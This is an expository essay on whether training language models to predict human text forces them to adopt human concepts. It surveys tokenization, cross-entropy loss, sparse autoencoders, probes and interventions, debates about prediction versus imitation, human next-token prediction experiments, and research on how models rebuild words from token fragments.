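# Whether training on human language forces language models to adopt human concepts

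## What text prediction trains, and what counts as a human concept

A large language model is a neural network trained first and mainly to predict text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns probabilities to what might come next, and training adjusts it to improve those probabilities. People wrote most of the documents, so a network that predicts them well might be expected to adopt human categories. Researchers have found many familiar categories inside such networks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, grammatical number, spatial location, truth and refusal among them. These findings don't show whether prediction had to produce these categories, or what else it produced. Predicting a document also means predicting its spelling, punctuation and line breaks.

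### From a sentence to a score

Software first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a chunk of text (a word, part of a word, a symbol or a line break) that the model receives as one integer. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to its token-splitting software, uses the example "tiktoken is great!" An older encoding cuts this sentence into six pieces: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". For gpt-4o-mini, a later model, OpenAI gives the integers 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. These may not correspond one to one with the pieces above, because gpt-4o-mini uses a different encoding that can cut the text in different places. As a rule of thumb, a token in English covers about four characters or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*.

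*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted a data compression method to split words by frequency. The vocabulary starts as single characters, and an algorithm repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. Common words end up whole, while rare ones stay in fragments such as "ik", which mean nothing by themselves.

The network that takes in the integers is usually a transformer. It looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe the central part of the design as a shared channel, the residual stream: the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer does two things. Its attention part moves information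 between positions, so that the vector at " is" can pick up something from the pieces of "tiktoken" before it. Its other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector h after layer L is a plain sum:

h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) is the vector the network looked up at the start, and each bracket holds what one layer added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. So the vector at " is" gives a probability for " great", " a", " not", and every other token that could follow.

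Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The measure is cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is

cost in bits = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit and a probability of 0.25 costs 2. Near-certainty (0.99) costs almost nothing, about 0.014 bits, while a probability of 0.01 costs about 6.6. Costs add up along a text. If the model gives " great" a probability of 0.25 and then gives "!" a probability of 0.5, the two tokens cost 3 bits together, which corresponds to a probability of one in eight for the pair. An optimisation procedure, gradient descent, nudges the network's internal numbers (its weights) in whatever direction lowers the average cost over a very large body of text.

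This score treats all tokens alike, so a line break given a probability of 0.5 adds exactly as much to the loss as a noun given a probability of 0.5. The score also depends only on the probabilities, so two networks that assign the same probabilities to the same text have the same loss, however different they are inside. Developers usually go on to post-train the network with additional signals from instructions, preferences or task rewards.

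### Features, and how researchers look for them

The loss doesn't directly show what happens inside a model, so researchers look inside it for features. The word has several uses, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes single neurons, directions in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input), entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. The most useful general sense is a direction or low-dimensional shape in a model's activations that tracks some property of the text or of the coming output. Finding one shows that the network's activity varies with that property, but not that the feature is the network's only way of representing it.

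Barez and colleagues at one point tie the word "feature" to concepts that humans can interpret. This is harmless for most purposes, but here it would answer part of the question by definition, since a network could then have no features outside human concepts. Under the looser sense of the word, whether a network has such features is an empirical question.

Single neurons often make poor features, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that networks pack in more features than they have dimensions, along overlapping directions. The usual tool for pulling the directions apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, set out the standard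 form. With x for the activation vector, the autoencoder computes

f = σ(Ex + b), and then x̂ = Df + c

where E, D, b and c are learned, and σ is a function that sets many values to zero. The list f is much longer than x. Each of its entries is a latent, and the matching column of D is the direction which that latent contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of f at zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent is active and try to describe what they share. Most latents are active on few tokens. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than a tenth of them.

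An SAE can find patterns that nobody specified in advance, but it cannot show that its dictionary is the one the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that the decomposition is not unique, and Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features stay the same. Labels can also mislead. A latent that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a narrower latent for that word activates instead.

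With a probe, the researcher instead picks a property first, labels examples of it, and trains a simple classifier or regression to read the property from the activations. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction while reviewing probes that recovered syntactic trees, facts and other information going well beyond the next-token prediction. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) had already noted that it was unclear what a good probing score established. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. If little remains, the original probe may have succeeded through its own capacity to learn.

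A probe may also detect the wrong property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Levinstein and Herrmann's tests of probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did poorly on negated statements, even after training on all the un-negated versions and on other negated examples. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a property that correlates with truth in the training sets but not elsewhere. *Representation in large language models* argues that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry correlational information about the property. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model has the concept of truth.

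To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change its activations and watch its behaviour. This is an intervention, and it may remove, replace or add a feature. Removal can be as simple as subtracting the part of the vector h that lies along a probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model then does worse at a task that should need the property, the removed information was contributing. An intervention is the best evidence that a model uses information, but it does not by itself show the whole mechanism, because the change may also disturb other features. A null result is weaker evidence, since the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

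*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes up a test, proposed by Freiesleben, that combines probing and intervention. Under this test, a part of a model represents a human concept if it becomes active when the input contains instances of the concept, and if manipulating that part changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. This is a reasonable standard for "represents", but applying it requires already knowing which concepts are the human ones.

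### What "human concept" can mean

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. It need not have a natural human description. The further claim that a concept is human can mean at least three different things.

On the narrowest reading, a human concept is the meaning of a word, which we can call a named concept. Named concepts vary by language. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (lighter blue) and *siniy* (darker blue) where English speakers can just say "blue". If only basic English words counted, a model that kept the two blues apart would have a non-human concept, even though the distinction is ordinary in Russian. This reading therefore only makes sense if it includes the vocabularies of all languages.

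On a second reading, a human concept is any category people use to sort things, whether or not they have a word for it. These are sorting concepts. For example, English speakers can sort pale blue cards from dark blue ones, though they call both blue. Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that having a word and having a representation are separate properties.

The widest reading of "human concept" counts anything a person could grasp once someone had explained it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, consider the objection that people need no new words for what goes on inside AI systems, because a longer description can stand in for a missing word. They largely concede that such a description, though cumbersome, may exist for any concept, but they reply that people communicate badly without short words they can combine freely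 (as "house" gives "houseboat" and "courthouse"). This is a good argument for coining words, but it doesn't show that people couldn't grasp the concepts. In a chess study that Hewitt and colleagues cite, Schut and colleagues extracted new playing concepts from the program AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters. On the widest reading, those concepts were human even before any person had learned them.

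The line between graspable and ungraspable concepts is blurry, because it depends on how long an explanation may be and who has to follow it. Almost any concept is graspable if a list of ten thousand cases counts as an explanation, but much of mathematics is not if the explanation must fit into a sentence that a child can follow.

English has no single word for the number of characters since the last line break, and hardly anyone sorts sentences by it, but anyone who can read understands the phrase. If a model has a feature that tracks this number, it has gone beyond human concepts by the standard of named concepts or sorting concepts, but not by the standard of graspable concepts. The network is the same in either case, so no experiment on it could decide between the two conclusions.

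### Three claims, and two strengths

"Language models have human concepts" also combines three claims about models. The containment claim is that models represent the concepts people use. The structure claim is that they organise those concepts as people do, for instance by treating the same concepts as similar. The completeness claim is that they represent nothing that human concepts can't express.

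Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Hewitt and colleagues picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, each with some concepts the other lacks, and they expect even the shared concepts to differ on close inspection. They therefore deny all three claims, although they assume this difference rather than try to prove it. Their best example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit that OpenAI researchers found and named in an early language model, whose activity matched the sentiment of a text reasonably well. The unit is evidence for containment but shows little about structure, because it may differ systematically from what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would therefore prefer to give it a new name.

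The choice among named, sorting and graspable concepts affects containment and completeness in opposite ways. If only named concepts count, containment requires the model to represent a long but limited list, and a single feature that the model uses but that has no word is enough to refute completeness. If all graspable concepts count, completeness is hard to refute, but containment requires the model to represent everything a person could ever be taught, which no one expects. Anyone who defends both claims has to use the same meaning of "human concept" for both.

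Probes are suited to testing containment. They need labels, so they can only detect categories that somebody has already thought of. SAEs are better suited to testing completeness because they start without labels, but researchers commonly judge the results by whether a latent has a readable description, which favours familiar concepts.

Each claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, training forces the result, so every network that reaches a low enough loss must have it. In the weak version, the result is only likely, given the text, architectures and optimisation methods that developers use. A hundred trained models that all have some concept are good evidence for the weak version. They cannot establish the strong version, which a single equally good predictor without the concept would refute. Because loss depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, an argument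 for the strong version has to show that no internal arrangement without the concept could produce probabilities as good.

The strong version of the claim fails if it covers every feature in a network. One could add a direction that tracks some bizarre quantity to any network, and the loss would not change as long as no later computation used that direction. The claim is therefore worth discussing only for features that the network uses. Pierucci and colleagues apply the same restriction to their formal split between human-interpretable and other representations.

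They also argue that containment is more likely than completeness. Human categories are prominent regularities in human text, and post-training selects for human instructions and preferences, so they expect a large overlap. They see no equivalent reason why every useful internal distinction should be a human one, and they cite theorems showing that transformers can approximate a very broad class of functions, whether or not those functions make sense to people. The first half of the argument is plausible, but it shows only that containment is likely, and only for categories that appear clearly in text. The theorems support the second half less than they appear to, because they concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. Gradient descent on human text might still settle on a much narrower and more familiar set of features.

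## Two arguments about what predicting text requires

One reason to expect language models to learn familiar features is that people used human concepts to write the text the models are trained on. According to the inheritance argument, a network that becomes good at predicting this text will adopt those concepts. The predictor argument is that a network could become very good at prediction without working as people do, because predicting what people write is a different task from writing it.

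### The inheritance argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The vocabulary of a language stores abstractions that people have found useful.
2. People use these abstractions when they think and write, and this leaves patterns in text.
3. The cheapest way to predict the text well is to recover the abstractions that produced the patterns.

If all three hold, a network under pressure to predict well and cheaply will come to represent human abstractions.

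*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) argues for the premise about vocabulary with the example of number words. Very few people, if any, could invent words for exact quantities, but people readily learn them with the rest of a language. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if everyone around them counts. On this view, a vocabulary contains thousands of such ready-made abstractions and compresses the human *Umwelt*, the world as people perceive it and deal with it. Lupyan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people learned categories more easily when the categories had names. These experiments are good evidence about human learners, but the same categories may not be easy for a transformer to learn.

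The next premise requires an explanation of how text can carry information about a concept when the thing itself never appears there. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, offer one based on conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, with reference to objects at most one part of that meaning. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass or exist only online. It is a stamp, roughly, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Text records many relations like these, so a model that assigns high probability to people attaching stamps to letters already has part of the concept.

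Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text with working out gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement. They also cite a result from dynamical systems theory that a record of one dimension of a system can sometimes be used to reconstruct the geometry of all its dimensions. Text is a similarly partial record of how people use concepts, and they find it plausible that it preserves some properties of those concepts.

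If conceptual role theory is right, the containment claim can't be true if the structure claim is entirely false. A model that related stamps to everything else in a completely unfamiliar way would not have the concept of a stamp.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that nobody can tell what a system means from its architecture, training data or objective, because meaning depends on how the system's internal states relate to each other. They make this argument against critics who hold that text prediction can never produce meaning, but it applies equally to anyone who holds that text prediction must produce it. They don't claim that training guarantees human meanings.

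The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, which is about efficiency. Lupyan and colleagues accept that a model can learn to expect "morning" after "Good" from simple transition probabilities. But they argue that a powerful enough learner, forced to predict well across a large and varied body of text, learns a model of the structure that produced the text. They borrow a slogan from social media that a model predicts the next token by doing "whatever it takes", though the slogan doesn't specify what prediction requires.

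Piantadosi and Hill illustrate this premise with AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data did not include zinc ions, but it often places the parts of a protein correctly around the spot where a zinc ion would sit. By learning to predict the shapes, it apparently also learned something about one of their causes.

But AlphaFold recovered chemistry because chemistry shaped its data, and concepts are not the only causes of text. An email program's width setting may determine where lines break, and a computer program may write a log file without anyone choosing the words. If good prediction recovers the causes of text, it should recover these too. The inheritance argument therefore supports containment, but the same reasoning counts against completeness on the narrower readings of "human concept".

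### A theorem about recovering concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to put the inheritance argument on a mathematical footing. They assume that text comes from a set of hidden variables c, which they describe as human-interpretable concepts. Each variable takes one of a limited set of values (a topic might be sports, politics or technology), and the variables may influence one another. Together they generate the context x and the next token y:

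p(x, y) = Σ p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c)

The sum runs over every combination of values that the concepts can take. The true probability of the next token then depends on the context only through the concepts:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) p(c|x)

The theorem concerns f(x), the vector that the network computes just before it produces the token scores. Under certain conditions,

f(x) ≈ A log p(c|x) + b

where log p(c|x) is a list with one entry for every combination of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. In other words, the network's last vector is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the concepts, plus a constant.

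The conditions are as follows:

- Training has succeeded perfectly, so the network's probabilities equal the true ones.
- The vocabulary is varied enough. If f(x) has n entries, there must be n + 1 tokens whose output vectors (the vectors that the network multiplies with f(x) to get their scores) differ in n independent directions.
- Swapping one of these tokens for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not the context is known.
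- The context and the next token together almost settle which combination of concepts produced them. If they settle it completely, the formula is exact.

Liu and colleagues consider these conditions mild. Perfect training is a standard assumption in proofs of this kind, though no real model is trained perfectly.

Part of the result is algebra about the network's last step. Write v(y) for the output vector of token y. Because each score is the product of f(x) with an output vector, any two tokens y and y₀ satisfy

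f(x) · (v(y) − v(y₀)) = log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x)

With n independent equations of this kind, one can solve for f(x), so the last vector is another way of writing down the next-token probabilities. This is a partial exception to the rule that loss doesn't constrain what happens inside a network, because the algebra doesn't fix the layers before the last vector.

Liu and colleagues need their assumption about where text comes from to get from the probabilities of tokens to those of concepts, and much of their conclusion comes from that assumption. Their theorem shows that a perfect predictor encodes the hidden causes of the text in a certain form, but they assume from the start that those causes are human concepts. The proof doesn't use the description "human-interpretable", so it would work for any discrete variables that met the conditions, including the number of tokens left on a line.

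The assumption is also hard to reconcile with real text, where spelling and layout help connect the context with the next token. In the equations, only c connects them. After the pieces "t" and "ik", for example, a good model should raise the probability of "token", and no topic or sentiment explains why. The equations can describe the text that models train on only if c includes variables for half-finished words and positions on a line, and then c is no longer a list of human concepts in the narrower senses.

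Unlike the informal argument, the theorem gives a reason to expect the representation to be linear, which would help explain why simple linear probes so often succeed. But even if the theorem's assumptions hold, the formula doesn't guarantee that the concepts can be recovered from the representation. Thirty concepts with two values each have more than a billion combinations, and A would have to compress a list of that length into a vector with a few thousand entries, so different probabilities for the concepts could produce the same vector.

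Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on 27 sets of word pairs differing in one binary concept, using models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. For each concept, they took the difference between the paired representations and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart. Each classifier lined up much more closely with the difference for its own concept than with the differences for other concepts. Some of this match is expected because the classifiers were trained on the same representations used to calculate the differences. Since people chose all 27 concepts in advance, the test provides evidence about containment but not completeness.

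### The predictor argument

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models), Yudkowsky (2023) asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting each next word in all the text on the internet. He argues that predicting the text well can require more intelligence than the people who wrote it had.

Yudkowsky's first example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. An entry might read "3599, 59, 61". Whoever wrote the line could pick 59 and 61 and multiply them. A predictor is given 3599 first, and has to factor it to give 59 a high probability. With large enough primes, factoring becomes hopeless, as he acknowledges, but writing the list stays easy.

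The second example uses a hash function, which turns text into a scrambled string. The string is easy to compute, but recovering the text from it is meant to be practically impossible. A person with a computer can easily write a page that gives the string first and the original text second, but predicting that text from the string requires reversing the function.

In both examples, the text is hard to predict because of its order. If the list gave the two primes first, a predictor would only have to multiply them. Tom Shlomi, a commenter on the essay, argues more generally that predicting each step of a process from the earlier steps takes no more ability than the process itself has, but that texts often describe an outcome before the details that led to it.

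Yudkowsky also argues that predicting an error is harder than making one. People misspell words without trying, but a predictor does better if it can work out which words a particular writer will misspell, so the loss rewards inferring who is writing. In his most extreme case, someone asked for random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no skill, but assigning it a 20% probability beforehand would take extraordinary knowledge of the speaker.

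These examples strongly support the conclusion that a model trained to imitate human text can acquire abilities that the people who wrote the text lack. In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explains that he was answering people who think it can't. On the prime list, a predictor that got better at factoring would keep lowering its loss well past the point at which any human writer would give up.

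He also thinks it would be surprising if GPTs "ended up thinking the way humans do", because their task is both different from being a human and harder. Most of the replies concern this inference.

### Hard tasks and limited networks

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay that what would minimise a loss is a poor guide to what a system will learn. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but we learn very little about human thought from this. Brains and language models both have limited resources, so they face what Kulveit calls a problem of "cognitive economy", which is how to use limited computation to reduce prediction error the most.

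Kulveit divides a person's errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error may often be to reproduce the process that caused it, in which case a limited predictor would come to resemble the person. Predicting random errors would take too many resources to be worthwhile. Kulveit therefore thinks that a network's limits can push it towards or away from human ways of thinking, depending on its architecture and what it has to predict.

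Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that GPTs are predictors and should be expected to think in ways very unlike humans. But he doubted that the task's difficulty means much when real models are far from the lowest possible loss. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in one sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A program can still win a third of its games without breaking any of the encryption. The hash pairs are similarly weak evidence, because a network that can't break the hash function is unlikely to contain much machinery for doing so.

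Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people would say, or by predicting what people would say. One can't tell which from the loss alone. One can ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, or to predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take. He expected each method to be better in some respects. He also thought that copying would stop mattering near the limit of perfect prediction, but that AI would transform the world well before then.

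A later commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that whether predicting text requires a different kind of thinking depends mostly on whether the task is different, not on whether it is harder. For example, multiplying large numbers is harder than multiplying small ones, but the same method works for both. The commenter added that the question mattered little in practice by 2024, because developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback.

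A system trained on a different task from ours may still think as we do. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, distinguishes the task that shapes a system from the mechanism the system ends up with. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a sum isn't thinking about either. He also cites predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. On this theory, a child learns addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child then works out the answer by adding.

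Alexander expects a language model to contain a model of the world much as a brain does, built on strange low-level machinery. His example is the curved shapes that Anthropic researchers found while studying how Claude predicts line breaks. Prediction created that machinery, he writes, but it "can involve arbitrary choices about how to represent and manipulate data". He is arguing against people who dismiss models as mere next-token predictors. But if the training task allows so many possible mechanisms, then neither the human origin of the text nor the strangeness of the task is enough to show what concepts a model has.

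### How well people predict the next token

People can write text but are poor at predicting it, which suggests that the two are different skills. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where 60 participants guessed each token in passages of web text, seeing the right answer after every guess. Across 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

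Some of the gap came from tokens, which the participants had not studied. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of this came from removing odd tokens and how much from removing many rare names that models know well, which the filter also did. The researchers left out line breaks and other invisible tokens, which made up 6.3% of the questions, because the website gave participants no way to guess them. The experiment therefore doesn't compare people and models on layout.

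A single best guess leaves out most of what the loss measures, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment on probabilities. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 participants saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2-small, a small language model, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. From these answers, the researchers estimated how well people would score if they gave a probability for every token. People scored worse than GPT-2-small. This result is weaker evidence than the first, because participants could choose only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring confusing, and people are often bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

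People write much more coherent text than GPT-2, but they predict text less well. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing requires only one reasonable continuation, while prediction requires probabilities for all the plausible ones. A model therefore has to use capacity on anything that helps it guess the next token, including features that don't affect whether a text seems coherent.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may have outperformed people because they store more general knowledge. The result therefore doesn't show that the models used unfamiliar concepts. More recent evidence fits this explanation. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies that compare models' probabilities with the time people take to read each word. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched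 reading times better. From around 2022 the relationship reversed, and the best models now predict upcoming words much better than readers do.

Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Such a model can recall more of the facts people have written down than a typical reader can, so it is much more likely to complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo".

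Other differences seem to be more about processing. Readers struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" because they lose track of which animal did what. Models' probabilities don't predict how much readers slow down at the main verb, perhaps because a transformer can search for several earlier words at once. So a model can share a distinction with people, such as subject versus object, but apply it in a different way.

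### What a low loss can force

Memory of facts and skill with grammar lower the loss, but so does keeping track of layout, and the gain is easy to calculate. Take a text in which every tenth token is a line break, and consider only how much a model pays for predicting whether the next token is a break. A model that always gives a break a probability of 0.1 pays for one break and nine other tokens on each line:

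−log₂ 0.1 − 9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 3.32 + 1.37 ≈ 4.7 bits

No other constant probability does better. Now take a model that gives the break a probability of 0.9 when it is due and 0.01 everywhere else:

−log₂ 0.9 − 9 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.15 + 0.13 ≈ 0.3 bits

Tracking the length of the line lowers the loss by about 4.4 bits per line. This reduction adds to any others the model achieves, because the probability of an ordinary token is the probability of no line break times the probability of that token given no break, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Understanding the topic well enough to raise the probability of one word on each line from 0.04 to 0.85 would lower the loss by the same amount, so the loss rewards tracking line length in the same way as it rewards tracking meaning.

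Averaged over ten tokens, the reduction in loss is 0.44 bits per token. The figures of Shlegeris and colleagues imply that GPT-J-6B's loss on ordinary text is about half a bit per token lower than that of GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model less than a quarter of its size. Their estimates are rough, and tracking layout helps unusually much on a text with perfectly regular lines. But on text like this, keeping track of the line would reduce loss nearly as much as using a considerably larger network.

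In this example, the word "forces" is partly justified. Any model with a loss below 4.7 bits per line must give the break different probabilities at different points on the line, so information about the position must reach the output. The loss doesn't determine how the network stores or computes that information. One network might count the tokens since the last break, while another might check whether the token nine places before the current one was a break and, if so, predict a break next. After the first line, both could give the same probabilities and have the same loss, although only the first network counts. They would differ on a text where one line ran long, but no line does here.

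The same holds for predicting what people write. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) compares a person and a computer predicting the output of a Python program. The person follows the program in their head, while the computer translates it into machine instructions, and both may get the right answer. A network trained only on log files might build a model of the program that wrote them, or it might memorise many logs and fill in the gaps between them. One commenter replied that language models resemble people making snap judgements, and proposed training a person and a transformer on the same partly predictable sequence to see whether they make the same mistakes. That would be a useful test of behaviour, but the two could make the same mistakes for different reasons.

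The inheritance argument needs a further premise, about limited capacity or a preference for simple solutions, to get from good predictions to particular internal variables. Without one, a huge table listing the right probabilities after every possible context would predict as well as a system that uses concepts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ contexts of just ten tokens, so no network could hold such a table. A network has to reuse what it learns in one context in others, which is a good reason to expect abstractions of some kind.

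These abstractions need not be human ones. Words are easy for people to learn and pass on, given human memory and human needs, but other categories may be easier for a transformer. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that different learners facing the same world converge on the same categories, would give some reason to expect human abstractions if it were true.

Limited capacity can even favor other patterns over human knowledge. Suppose that 1% of the training text has regular lines like those in the example. Tracking them saves an average of 0.0044 bits per token over all the training text. A fact that comes up once in a million tokens and saves ten bits each time saves an average of only 0.00001 bits per token. If both took up the same amount of the network, and there was room for only one, the network would reach a lower loss by tracking the lines.

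## From token fragments to words and spellings

Some of the patterns a language model has to learn come from its tokenizer rather than from the people who wrote the text. The tokenizer often splits words where no speaker would.

### Where the cuts fall

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give the example of "northeastern" in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits the word into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". A speaker would split it after "north", but none of these pieces ends there.

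These cuts come from byte-pair encoding, the method of repeatedly merging frequent neighbours. To cut up a word, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. Llama's list is tens of thousands of merges long, but a short invented one produces the same cuts (ignoring the space):

| Merge | The word afterwards |
|---|---|
| none yet | n o r t h e a s t e r n |
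| h + e | n o r t he a s t e r n |
| o + r, then or + t | n ort he a s t e r n |
| s + t, then a + st | n ort he ast e r n |
| e + r, then er + n | n ort he ast ern |
| ast + ern | n ort he astern |

In this list, the merge of h and e determines the outcome. The two letters join early because the pair is so common in English, regardless of meaning or grammar, and the h is then no longer available to complete "north".

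A tokenizer can also split the same word in different ways. Llama's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens if it is capitalized and four if it isn't. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) found that GPT-4's vocabulary has 11 tokens for "apple", and that versions of "strawberry" with different capitalization, spacing and punctuation split into a total of 22 distinct tokens. The model receives all these tokens as unrelated integers, so it has to learn from their use which ones belong together.

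### Rebuilding words

At each position, a language model's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so it usually can't represent a whole word before the word's last fragment. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the whole word is represented at that fragment. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and artificially split them into fragments, such as "ca" and "ts". They compared the vector at the last fragment with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. By layer 15 of Llama-2-7b's 32 layers, the closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases.

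Words without a token of their own have no such vector to compare with. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues copied the vector at the last fragment into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the right word up to 64% of the time, though it had never received such vectors as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the right word. The model may have no whole-word representation of them, or the prompt may fail to retrieve it.

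As the model combines fragments into a word, information about the fragments fades. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each position. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for the earlier fragments and for the last token itself. Other positions didn't show this drop. The information may survive in a form that linear probes can't read.

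Feucht and colleagues also used the drop to search text for sequences that a model treats as units. The ten highest-scoring sequences for Llama-2-7b included "storm", "excursion" and a row of 72 equals signs (eight tokens). Llama-3-8b has a larger vocabulary, so it splits fewer words, and only about 5% of the sequences found for it in Wikipedia were words or names. The rest included "by per capita income" and commands from the typesetting language LaTeX. The method missed nearly all multi-token words, and there is no list of a model's true units to check it against. But if the scores are roughly right, models group tokens that regularly occur together, whether or not they form a word.

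Interventions show the mechanism more clearly. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, compared split words that share a fragment, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Llama-2-7b rebuilt "poor" well from its pieces and "error" badly. They copied the attention output of the network's second layer at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. In pairs like this, the change moved the vector near the end of the network 53% of the way toward the one a successful run produces for the copied word. A similar test on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect.

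For pairs that share their first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the same layer's MLP closed 53% of the gap. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found both stages in twelve models, though in some the stages span as many as ten layers. They tested only words that have their own token, so the mechanism may differ for words that are always split into fragments.

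Splitting a word where it makes sense to people isn't necessarily easier for the model. Llama-2-7b handled "ad" + "vanced" almost as if it were the intact word "advanced". After "advance" + "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

The rebuilt word also affects the model's answers. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked Llama-2-7b for the capitals, it was right 88% of the time. Removing the few MLP outputs that matched the country's name cut accuracy to 41%, while removing the same number at random cut it only to 74%.

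Kaplan and colleagues think the MLPs look words up in a kind of internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject a simple lookup because scaling the MLP's output up or down changed the result smoothly. This is weak evidence against a lookup, since adding more or less of a looked-up vector could also have a smooth effect.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, giving models ordinary questions split into single-character tokens. On a set of easy science questions, Gemma-2-9B lost only 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and 97% of the usual tokens were recoverable from its internal vectors. Removing the directions for these tokens in early layers made the answers much worse. But Qwen2.5-7B lost even less accuracy (2.3 points) with only 54% of the tokens recoverable, so rebuilding the usual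 tokens may not be the only way models can process such text.

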